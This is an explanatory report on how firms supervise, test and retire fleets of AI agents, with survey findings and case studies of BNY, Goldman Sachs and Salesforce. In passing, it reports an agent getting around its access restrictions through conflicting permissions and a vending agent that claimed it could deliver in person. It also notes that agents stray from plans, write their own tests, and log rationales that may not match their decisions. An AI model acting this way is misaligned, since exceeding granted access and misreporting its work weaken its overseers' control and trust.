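# How firms supervise, evaluate and retire fleets of AI agents

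## What supervising a fleet of AI agents involves

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools, such as a mailbox, database, web browser or payment system, to carry out a task in several steps, with some freedom to choose the steps. A firm's fleet is all the agents it runs, whoever built them. Fleets are growing mainly at large companies. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, presented in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

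Supervising a fleet of AI agents involves deciding what each agent may do, checking its work, taking over the cases it cannot finish, testing it when its underlying model changes, and turning it off. Firms have only recently begun to treat this as a field of management with its own jobs and software. Most public information about it comes from companies that are describing their own practices or that sell agent products.

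### An agent, a chatbot and a script

Suppose a manufacturer orders 500 steel brackets. The supplier emails an invoice for 500, but the warehouse has recorded receiving only 480. A clerk can paste the invoice into a chatbot, a program that answers a person's messages, and ask whether the figures agree, but must do everything else by hand. Scripted automation handles more of the work, though with less ability to interpret the invoice. A script reads the total from a fixed place on the page, compares it with the order and pays if the two match. It is easy to test because it does the same thing every time, but it fails if the supplier moves the total elsewhere on the page.

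An agent with the goal of settling the invoice could open the order, look up the delivery record, find the gap of 20 brackets, search the mailbox for word of a second shipment, write to the supplier and prepare a part payment. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and the agent may take different steps for the next invoice. IBM, which sells software for managing agents, explains in its guide *What is AI agent management?* that developers fix the rules of traditional software in advance, while agents respond to changing inputs and so behave less predictably. A firm can test only a sample of the paths an agent might take, whereas it can test nearly every path of a script. Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) reported in *One year of agentic AI*, a McKinsey article that is otherwise positive about the technology, that some companies were already rehiring people where agents had failed.

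Failures can also be hard to see one step at a time. *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees liked. But it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business had lost money by the end of the month. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that no single wrong output was to blame. A supervisor who reviewed the discounts one at a time might well have allowed each of them.

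### The life of one agent

Before any software runs, people must first decide whether the invoice task suits an agent. If nearly all invoices come from ten suppliers in one format, a script is cheaper and easier to check. If they arrive in forty formats and many lead to disputes, an agent can help. Whoever makes this decision should also name an owner, who answers for what the agent does. The head of accounts payable is a more natural choice than the engineer who built the agent, because the accounts department has to deal with any wrong payment.

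Then the owner and the security staff settle the permissions: which systems the agent may read, which it may change, and the largest amount it may handle. The invoice agent might read orders and delivery records, write to suppliers and prepare payments, but be unable to change a supplier's bank details, since a fraudster would ask for that change. Other actions, such as payments above €5,000, might require a person's approval first. IBM gives examples from other departments, such as a legal research agent that can search approved document collections but not confidential personnel records, and coding agents that may suggest changes but may not put them into live use without human review.

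Day to day, people mostly manage the flow of invoices rather than decide on individual ones. They choose which suppliers to hand over first, which instruction to reword after a week of complaints, and when to pause. Some firms give this work to an agent manager, an employee who sets an agent's goals, watches its results and corrects it.

The easiest measure of an invoice agent is the share of invoices it finishes without a person, but this is misleading because the share also rises when the agent pays invoices it should have questioned. The owner also needs to know the share of payments that were right, which requires somebody to redo the matching by hand for a sample. Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Anthropic repeated the vending experiment with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the business in Anthropic's own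 offices did much better. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost money, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish, as Gardhouse and colleagues recount. An invoice agent that does well with domestic suppliers therefore needs a new test before it handles foreign ones.

Escalation means handing a case from an agent to a person, either under a rule or at the agent's own request. The owner writes the rules (a new supplier, a mismatch above two percent, an amount over some limit) and decides who receives the cases and how soon that person must act. IBM describes an agent that processes expense claims and passes high-value ones on for further review. Escalation at the agent's own request is less dependable, because it works only if the agent detects that it can't handle the case. In the first vending experiment, for example, Claude offered to deliver products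 in person, which it could not do.

The model an agent runs on usually belongs to another company, which withdraws old versions from time to time. This is called model retirement, and it forces customers to move their agents to a newer version. The owner then has to decide whether the agent is still good enough. Staff usually check this with a regression test, a fixed set of tasks they run on the new version to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. In this case, the tasks would be old invoices with known right answers. A test can't determine what to do if the new model does better overall but worse on one important supplier.

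To decommission an agent, the owner sets a shutdown date, passes open disputes to people, and makes sure that the agent's credentials no longer work, its nightly tasks are gone, and somebody has archived or deleted the invoice data it stored. If the agent's account stays active, the firm has an unmonitored login that can prepare payments.

### Where to place the person

Much of this comes down to how often a human being looks, and when. There are three common arrangements.

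A firm can have a clerk approve each action before the agent takes it, so that no payment goes out unseen. The agent can then work no faster than the clerk reads. A clerk who has seen two hundred correct payments in a row can also easily fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Alternatively, the clerk can review the work after the agent has finished the whole batch. The more the agent produces, the more the clerk has to read. Because this review comes late, it works much better for ledger entries that the clerk can reverse than for payments that have left the bank.

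Under supervision by exception, people see only the cases that an agent escalates or that a rule or monitor flags. This takes the least human time per invoice, although someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. People won't see a wrong payment that isn't escalated or flagged.

At Anthropic, agents waiting for human input accounted for 80 percent of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a *Fortune* report on the company's study of its own workforce. That figure covers all waiting, including for the next instruction, so approvals explain only part of it. The study itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), adds that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees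 do not try to read it all and have turned to what the study calls meta-work, which means monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing. The share of interactive sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Anthropic makes Claude and uses it more heavily than almost any other firm would, so these numbers are probably well above what an ordinary company sees today. The same trend seems plausible at other firms, though. As agents produce more, people can no longer read all of it, and the firm drifts towards supervision by exception even if nobody decided on it. A firm can also use all three arrangements for one agent. The manufacturer, for example, might require approval for large payments, review a weekly sample of small ones, and otherwise rely on escalation.

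### Why counts of agents do not compare

Companies often announce how many agents they have. In January 2026, Bob Sternfels, the head of McKinsey, told the *Harvard Business Review* that the firm employs 40,000 humans and 20,000 agents, for a total of 60,000, and that it had 3,000 agents a year and a half earlier (Ignatius 2026, *We Want to Make Ourselves Better*). That same month, he put the number of agents closer to 25,000, and a company representative confirmed the higher figure, according to IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future*. The bank BNY, which has a similar headcount, reports about 140 agents.

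Taken at face value, McKinsey has one agent for every 1.6 employees and BNY one for every few hundred. The two firms are probably counting different things, since it is hard to believe that a consultancy has automated its work nearly 180 times as far as a bank. BNY counts what it calls digital employees, each of which has a human manager and so resembles a post on an organisation chart. Sternfels did not define McKinsey's unit in the interview, but elsewhere the firm uses "agent" for something smaller. McKinsey's *AI Agents at Scale* describes agents as "self-directed AI systems used for specific goals" that work in teams to automate large processes, and one process can contain a great many agents in that sense. An article in McKinsey Quarterly describes a bank that modernised its software with 100 agents under five human supervisors. That project alone used more than two thirds as many agents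 as BNY counts in total.

The number of agents depends on how a firm counts them. The manufacturer may regard its invoice agent as one agent, or as four if its engineers built it from separate parts to read, match, write to suppliers and prepare payments. Copies of those four parts in ten national subsidiaries would make forty. Counting every fresh run of the software would bring the total to thousands in a month. The invoices and the amount of checking they need are the same under every method of counting.

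The number of agents also does not show how much work they do. McKinsey's agents produced 2.5 million charts in six months, IBTimes UK reports. That averages about four charts a week for each of its 25,000 agents. Presumably most of them do other work or are seldom used, but the total does not show which. The count may also be incomplete. IBM warns of "agent sprawl", in which departments set up agents independently and the firm loses track of how many it has.

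Wilmers and colleagues count hours instead. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Hours are a sounder measure of scale because relabelling one agent as four doesn't change the total, but they are still a poor guide to how much a person had to check. Sternfels didn't give the figures that would be useful for supervision, which are how many approvals and escalations reach each person in a day and what share of the work no person sees.

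### What EU law requires

Some of these choices will become legal duties in the European Union. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers most agents because they fit its broad definition of an AI system, but its rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, or if its intended use lies in one of eight listed areas. According to the European Commission, these areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, and migration, asylum and border control. If the manufacturer also used an agent to sift job applications, that agent would fall under employment, whereas handling invoices is not in any of the listed areas.

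Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. If the system presents a risk, the firm must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The firm must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee, and neither requires a person to approve each action, apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification.

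Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems that firms intend to run largely without people. Supervision by exception, in which a competent person can stop the system but never looks at most of the cases, is open to dispute.

Firms have some time to work this out, because in June 2026 the member states' governments postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August that year. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

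## What surveys say about how deployed agents are supervised

Firms seldom publish their rules for supervising agents, so the broadest evidence comes from asking the people who build and use them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind, by researchers at several American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents and collected 306 responses to an online questionnaire. The 20 agents included one that prepares requests for insurance approval, one that helps with human resources work and one that moves old code to a newer version of its software. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot with real users. Every question was optional, so the number of answers behind each figure varies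 and is sometimes small.

### How long agents work alone

Of the sixty respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said at most ten, and 47 percent said fewer than five. A step is roughly one action, such as looking up a record. The manufacturer's invoice agent would take five or six steps to deal with the 20 missing brackets, so with a limit of ten it would come back to a person about once per disputed invoice.

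In the interviews, engineers said they chose such limits to keep the agents reliable. Sixteen of the 20 agents follow a sequence of tasks that people set in advance. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom only within each task. Only one agent could explore without such a plan, and it worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real systems.

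Many teams also restricted their agents' access. Six let them read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in live computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around those restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

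Prototypes and research systems ran for longer than deployed ones, more often taking tens of steps or having no limit. Pan and colleagues conclude that firms tighten control as they move towards deployment. That is plausible, but they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so the loosely controlled prototypes may never have reached customers.

Individual users describe similar caution. In late April 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. The published chart puts the total at 60 percent, with 36 percent never letting agents complete tasks without intervention and 24 percent rarely doing so. Another 19 percent sometimes allow it, 15 percent often do, and 6 percent let agents work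 for long periods without stepping in. Stack Overflow defined "never" strictly, as reviewing all output before the agent changes anything or opens a file.

These results come from a question about respondents' own workflows, so they don't show how much autonomy employers allow. A developer may stop an agent every few minutes because the firm demands it or because the last run went badly, and the answers do not distinguish the two. In the trade press, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) nonetheless took the results as evidence that most organisations still limit their agents' autonomy. Stack Overflow's closest question about employers was whether IT or security policies stop people from using agents, and 28 percent agreed while 63 percent disagreed. However, a firm that permits agents may still restrict what they do.

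The answers are also weak evidence about fleets, because few respondents supervised many agents. In Stack Overflow's sample, 68 percent of those describing their setup worked with a single agent, 17 percent with several specialised ones and 16 percent with several that overlap or coordinate. A person watching one agent can stop it often, which isn't practical for someone watching thirty.

### How teams check the work

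In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 31 respondents answered a question about how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74 percent used human evaluation, 52 percent used another AI model as a judge, and 42 percent used fixed rules. Respondents could select several methods, so the 74 percent includes everyone who uses human evaluation at all. The question therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that 74 percent depend "primarily" on human evaluation.

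Human evaluation is mostly expert review, in which someone who knows the work judges whether the output is right. For invoices, this would be an accounts clerk who redoes the matching. During development, experts help write test cases and judge trial answers. Once the agent is live, they approve or reject what it proposes. The 74 percent covers both kinds of review, but only the second can stop a wrong payment before it goes out.

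A fixed rule can check that a payment does not exceed the order, but not whether an answer to an employee's question about parental leave was accurate and tactful. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is why rules were used less often than review by people or models.

A model acting as judge scores the agent's output. This is cheap enough to do for every case, but all the interviewed teams that used a judge also kept human reviewers. In two of those teams, the judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

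The spot checks catch few errors. Suppose the judge passes 9,500 of 10,000 invoices and clerks re-check one percent of those, or 95. If two percent of the passed invoices are wrong, there are 190 errors, and the clerks will find about two. They get a rough idea of the error rate, but nearly all the wrong payments still go out.

Teams also use A/B tests, in which they randomly split incoming cases between two versions of an agent and compare the results. The manufacturer could give half its invoices to an agent with reworded instructions and count complaints from suppliers. This shows only which version does better on the chosen measure. Both versions may make the same mistake, and a supplier who is overpaid is unlikely to complain.

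Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal benchmark, which they define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. Of the other five, one wrote its benchmark from scratch with experts and four assembled theirs from material such as old logs and support tickets. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data for a benchmark, and a company that adapts its agent to each client would need a new benchmark for each one. A benchmark could also serve as a regression test, because a new model can break a working agent. At least one team keeps old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

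Only 39 percent of respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human staff. Most of these teams therefore have not measured whether the agent makes fewer errors than whatever came before it. In some fields, mistakes also take time to show. Those of an AI agent used in insurance may surface only as financial losses or as delays in approving a patient's treatment.

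### What developers check, and what they skip

Coding agents should be the easiest to supervise, since a developer can run the code and its tests within minutes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu asked 17 developers how they supervise their coding agents. Dhanorkar interviewed each of them for about an hour in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents every day.

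Much of the work of supervising an agent comes before it starts. Some developers maintain a file of standing instructions about the project, or a list of things the agent must never delete. Others keep the default settings, and one had received an agent from another team without choosing or knowing which model it ran on. Many then draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer learned not to leave an agent unsupervised after it made a technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project.

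Hardly anyone watched the agent while it was working. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable. One developer found that the agent did not get back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The developers talked most about checking the finished work, and how carefully they did it depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was tiring because there was a lot of code and the developers hadn't written it themselves. Each fix also required another full review, since the agent might have changed something unrelated.

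To get through all this, the developers took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four:

- They read the agent's plan instead of its code, and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, diagrams and the names of functions for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier.

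Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for developers with more code than they have time to check. But the shortcuts have weaknesses. Some of the same developers complained that agents stray from their instructions, so an agent may not follow its plan. Passing tests mean little if the tests are bad, and sometimes the agent wrote them. The last shortcut should worry firms most, because it leaves checking weakest where the person is least able to spot an error.

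Reviewers who approve whatever the agent proposes look the same in a survey as careful ones. A respondent who ticks "human evaluation" may read every line of the agent's output or only glance at a summary.

The interviews show that experienced developers take these shortcuts, but 17 accounts are too few to estimate how common the shortcuts are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The researchers had not planned this, but developers at other firms were reluctant to talk because of confidentiality agreements. Most participants had generous budgets and early access to new tools, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are less risky to leave unwatched. Dhanorkar and colleagues also asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the division into stages partly reflects their questions.

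### What has changed since 2025

Both academic studies describe 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. No independent survey of firms appears to have repeated their questions since. The largest newer survey, which Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) announced in October, drew more than 30,000 responses, but from individuals rather than firms. McKinsey surveyed organisations, but its figures on scaling up agents don't show how firms supervise them.

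In Stack Overflow's April survey, 59 percent of respondents used agents at work, up from 31 percent in 2025, and daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57 to 47 percent, and the share who said the same of security fell from 56 to 44 percent. The 2025 figures come from the company's much larger annual survey, so some of the change may be due to different people answering.

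It is harder to say whether people now supervise agents less, because Stack Overflow gives no 2025 figure for autonomy. The ten-step limit probably no longer holds at the most advanced firms. At Anthropic, where agents work several times as many hours as employees, it is hard to see how a person could intervene every ten steps. Insurers and banks may have changed much less.

### Who answers, and what they cannot report

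None of these samples is random. Our World in Data (2026) explains that anyone can take Stack Overflow's annual survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, an online course and events for people who build agents. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even in a random sample, 74 percent of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

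People who like AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, as the organisers of a 2026 survey of 7,258 web developers acknowledge in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*. This probably inflates the figures for use. It could skew the figures for supervision either way, since enthusiasts may give their agents more freedom, while engineers talking to researchers about reliability have reason to sound careful. Most of the respondents who told Pan and colleagues their job were also technical staff, who know how they designed the review but not necessarily what reviewers do when they are tired.

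Surveys by vendors deserve less weight, because the vendor picks the questions, the respondents and the results to advertise. Sonar sells tools that check code, and its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* highlights a problem with verification, which is what those tools are for. Temporal sells software for running agents, and in its *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), 91 percent of engineers report that agents have improved or "revolutionized" their productivity. Both results may be true, but each company would have had little reason to promote the opposite result.

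The less commercial sources also have interests. Stack Overflow sells companies a knowledge product for their AI systems and licenses its data to improve AI "performance and trust", so doubts about agents' accuracy don't hurt its business. Pan and colleagues received gifts from Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, among others, but they publish their questionnaire and the number of answers behind their charts, so readers can see that some of the percentages are based on few answers.

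The most serious gap in these surveys is failures that nobody noticed or wanted to mention. Pan and colleagues restricted their main results to agents in production or pilots, so the 68 and 74 percent figures exclude agents that firms had withdrawn for poor performance. A team whose experts see only the cases a judge model flags as doubtful can truthfully report few errors, because it never checks most of the others. A developer who only skims code can also truthfully say that a person reviews it. Records of behaviour, such as how often users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code approve its requests, are a better guide than survey answers to how carefully people review an agent's work.

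## BNY's digital employees and their human managers

The American bank BNY records how often its staff approve the work of its agents and how often they send it back. BNY holds $59.4 trillion in assets for its clients and moves about $2.5 trillion a day, so mistakes can be expensive. Most public information about its agents comes from its own executives or from a case study Microsoft published in May 2026. Neither source is neutral. Microsoft sells the bank cloud computing and AI assistants, and BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, joined the board of OpenAI in summer 2026, as he mentions in Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026).

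### What the bank counts

A digital employee at BNY is a group of agents with a single identity. Microsoft reports that each has a login, an avatar, an employee number in the corporate directory, and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Vince said in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* that a login and an email address let it work inside the bank's systems much as a person would. A separate login also helps with supervision, because the bank can limit what the account may do and tell its actions apart from those of staff.

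The number of digital employees at BNY rose quickly until March 2026 and then levelled off. *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (Morris, 2025) reported "dozens" in July 2025. By October there were over 100. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026), a CNBC report from February, put the number at 134. The bank gave a figure of about 140 for the end of March, according to American Banker's *BNY CEO says AI is a jobs creator, not a destroyer* (2026). In August, Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026) reported "over 140".

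The bank has also built many AI systems that it does not call digital employees. It had 117 "AI solutions" in production at the end of September 2025, as American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms* reported, and more than 400 by November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). More than 20,000 employees had made their own assistants on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform, according to BNY slides from August 2025.

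Microsoft describes supervisors and directory numbers only for BNY's 140 or so digital employees. An analyst who builds an assistant to summarise risk reports is probably its owner and the only person who checks it. BNY's best-documented supervision covers a small part of its fleet, though probably the part that could do the most damage.

### How the payment agent works

BNY's payments staff used to correct by hand thousands of payment instructions a day that had missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields. The bank first tried scripted automation, but engineers had to write out every step through every screen, and its mix of old and new systems kept causing problems. Rachel Lewis, a senior operations manager at the bank, told Microsoft that because of the upkeep people "were effectively doing two jobs instead of one".

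In spring 2025 her team and the bank's engineers built an agent for one narrow part of this work. If a cross-border payment to a supplier in York lacks a country code, for example, the agent sends the supplier's address to a mapping service to find out whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then validates the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft says BNY deliberately kept the task small because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer. A small task is also easier to review, because the reviewer only has to check one correction against an address.

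Lewis reports that validations that once took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have dropped by nearly 80 percent. Both figures come from the bank and its supplier Microsoft, which gives no starting numbers, dates or comparison group. Open investigations can fall because fewer payments go wrong or because staff close cases faster. Other changes to the payment systems may have helped too.

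It is also unclear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. If the bank corrects 3,000 payments a day, cutting the time for each from five and a half minutes to 30 seconds would reduce the daily total from 275 hours to 25, or from about 34 people working eight-hour days to about three. If the 30 seconds include the review, the reviewer has less than half a minute to compare the address with the country, which may be enough for a well-known city but not for a village with an ambiguous name. If they don't, and a reviewer needs two minutes per payment, the bank still needs 100 hours of human work a day and saves 175 hours, rather than the 250 implied by the published times.

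Other digital employees also need approval, including one that answers clients' questions about payments. When a client asks why a transfer has not settled, the agent judges how urgent the message is, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply. It works all night, but a human manager must read each draft before the client receives it. Microsoft reports that such inquiries used to wait days and now get an answer the same day. Digital employees that repair software also submit their patches to a manager for approval, Allwork.Space reported in June 2025. BNY planned to give them email and Microsoft Teams so that they could ask colleagues for help with problems they could not solve.

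People are unlikely to approve everything, however. Microsoft also says the digital employees help BNY process more than 500,000 images of cheques a day. At ten seconds per image, a person would need nearly 1,400 hours to check one day's cheques. For most of this work, people at BNY must check only samples or doubtful cases, but Microsoft does not describe how the bank identifies the doubtful ones.

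### From first proposal to offboarding

Before an agent goes live at BNY, it has to pass a sixteen-step process. The steps include review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations, in which a bank's specialists test whether a model is reliable enough for its intended use. Microsoft doesn't list all sixteen steps, or report how long they take and how many proposals fail. The failure rate would be especially useful for judging whether the process screens out proposals or only delays them.

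The review boards may soon have much more to do. BNY is exploring a tool that would let any employee record how they do a task and have Eliza draft instructions for a new digital employee. Drafting, which used to take weeks, would take about an hour. If this leads to more proposals and the bank doesn't add reviewers, proposals will wait longer or get less attention.

Once an agent is running, its manager follows it on a live dashboard with four measures:

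- Processed volume: how many transactions it has handled.
- Cycle times: how long each one took.
- Missed transactions: probably those it should have handled but did not, though Microsoft doesn't define the term.
- Approval outcomes: how often reviewers accepted its work or sent it back.

The first two measures would look just as good if the agent worked quickly but made mistakes. The third can reveal unfinished work. Only approval outcomes give evidence of whether the finished work was right, and they are only as reliable as the reviewers.

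Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told the research firm Forrester that every action of a digital employee is auditable and that "the rationale is logged" (*BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*). Forrester, which sells advice to companies, worked with BNY for months and is enthusiastic about the results. An investigator can use these logs to trace how a wrong payment happened. The logged rationale deserves more caution than the logged actions, because the model wrote it and it may not match what led to the decision.

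Managers also give digital employees performance reviews. A review can persuade a person to work differently or affect their pay, but with an agent the manager can only have someone change its instructions, permissions or model, or stop using it. The review is still useful because it sets a date when somebody has to decide whether to keep using the agent. Calling software an employee may also change how carefully people check its work, but testing that would take experiments rather than case studies.

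Michelle O'Reilly, BNY's head of talent, is developing what the bank calls a Digital Employee Agency, which was still a plan in May 2026. A manager would describe a piece of work, and the system would recommend an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. The agency would also handle onboarding, scorecards and a structured offboarding when a better version becomes available. It would need to cover other retirements too, since an agent may also have to be removed because its task has ended or its results are poor. Microsoft's case study does not explain how BNY would shut an agent down.

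### When reviewers send back correct work

The payment agent's team noticed that reviewers were sending back some of the agent's correct responses. Microsoft attributes this to habits from the way people used to do the work. For example, a reviewer might expect an address in a certain order and return one that was correct but arranged differently. The team handled the problem as it would with a new hire, through "coaching, recalibration, retraining".

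These reviewers had the opposite problem to automation bias, and they were evidently reading what the agent gave them. But their habits made the approval rate misleading, because it measures only how often the reviewer and the agent agree. If the agent corrects 1,000 payments and gets 970 right, its approval rate depends on who reviews them:

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Corrections approved | Approval rate |
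|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge every correction accurately | 30 of 30 | 970 | 97% |
| Catch every error, but return a tenth of the correct work out of habit | 30 of 30 | 873 | 87% |
| Approve everything | 0 of 30 | 1,000 | 100% |

The agent is equally accurate in all three cases, but it gets its best score from the reviewers who catch no errors. In general, the approval rate is *as* + (1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the share of the agent's work that is correct, *s* is the chance that a reviewer approves correct work, and *f* is the chance that a reviewer approves wrong work. A dashboard that shows only the approval rate cannot separate these three quantities, so a rise from 87 to 97 percent could come from a better agent, reviewers who reject less correct work, or reviewers who approve more wrong work.

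It therefore matters whether the team retrained the reviewers or the agent, which Microsoft leaves unclear. If the reviewers gave up their old habits, they would waste less time questioning correct work, and the higher approval rate would be closer to the agent's real accuracy. If engineers adjusted the agent to suit those habits, approvals would rise but the payments would be no more accurate. Coaching also carries a risk, because reviewers who hear that many of their objections were mistaken may stop raising good ones.

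In Microsoft's account, the agent's own team concluded that the returned work had been correct. The team may well be right, but it had an interest in the answer. A more reliable test would have someone outside the team judge a random sample of approved and returned corrections without knowing which were which. The bank could also insert some deliberately wrong corrections and count how many the reviewers caught.

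A wrong country code in a payment can cause a visible failure later, such as a rejection by the receiving bank, so BNY could also compare these failures with the approvals that preceded them. The reported fall in investigations is closer to this kind of evidence than an approval rate is, but a count of new investigations per thousand payments would be more convincing.

### How many digital employees one manager oversees

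In February 2026, when Lewis was head of payment operations, she oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people, according to Picker and Shah's report for CNBC. One senior executive's figure doesn't show how many digital employees a manager at the bank usually has, but at nine each, fifteen managers could cover all 134.

Lewis answered for nine digital employees, but that number is also a poor guide to how much checking their work required. Someone who leads thousands of people cannot personally review thousands of payment corrections a day, so other employees must do most of the reviewing. At two minutes per correction, 3,000 corrections a day would occupy about a dozen full-time reviewers for the payment agent alone. A firm that planned for one manager per nine agents would badly underestimate how many people it needed.

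### Who may build an agent

BNY encourages employees outside engineering to build agents. More than a third of its staff have built one on Eliza, Forrester reports, and by May 2026 about 2,300 had completed a 40-hour course that required each to build a working prototype. Lewis told Business Insider, according to Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, that employees who propose a digital employee also get the chance to build it. These employees know the work well, so they may spot mistakes that an engineer would miss, but they may also be less likely to notice that an agent has more access than it needs.

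In October 2026 Goldman Sachs tightened its internal rules, reserving Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools for engineers and "strats", its quantitative developers, according to KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of 2 November. Traders had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading flows and to produce texts and charts. This work has slowed again because the traders have no internal substitute for now. As recently as July, Marco Argenti, the bank's technology chief, had praised staff outside technology for building tools that they then passed on to developers.

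Goldman cited productivity and risk management, PYMNTS reports. KIberblick finds the explanation thin and suspects that the real problem is a lack of rules and training. The criticism is reasonable, but training would not settle who maintains a trader's homemade monitoring tool after the trader leaves, especially if an agent wrote the code and the trader never fully understood it.

BNY and Goldman are regulating different things, so they are less opposed than PYMNTS's headline suggests. Claude Code can write and run programs, whereas an assistant on Eliza stays on a platform that BNY controls. BNY also puts agents through its sixteen steps before they go live in its operations. Goldman has not given up on agents. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported in February that the bank had spent six months working with Anthropic's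 engineers on agents for trade accounting and client vetting.

Both banks therefore keep central control over agents in their core operations, and differ mainly over the small tools that employees make for themselves. Goldman avoids some of the risk of these tools but loses the useful work they could do, while BNY gets that work but has to keep track of assistants made by thousands of people. Deutsche Bank takes a third approach, PYMNTS reports, giving coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holding each developer responsible for the code they submit. This makes someone accountable for every piece of code, but doesn't give developers more time to check it.

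## Customer service agents at Salesforce and Klarna

The American software company Salesforce and the Swedish payments company Klarna let their AI customer service agents answer customers directly, whereas managers at BNY read an agent's replies before clients do. Under this supervision by exception, a person steps in only if the customer asks for one or a rule escalates the case. How well it works depends on the escalation rules and on how the firm counts the conversations that no employee reads.

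Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform that other companies use to build agents. It also runs its own Agentforce agent on its help site, partly to show those companies that the platform works. Almost every figure about that agent therefore comes from Salesforce itself.

### The help site agent and its early mistakes

The agent answers questions about Salesforce's products, from forgotten passwords to programming problems. It searches about 740,000 help articles and other documents for relevant passages and uses those passages to write a reply. Salesforce launched it in October 2024, in English only, for a tenth of logged-in users. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, told VentureBeat that there were about 126 conversations in the first week, so he and his team could read every one. By July 2025 there were about 45,000 a week.

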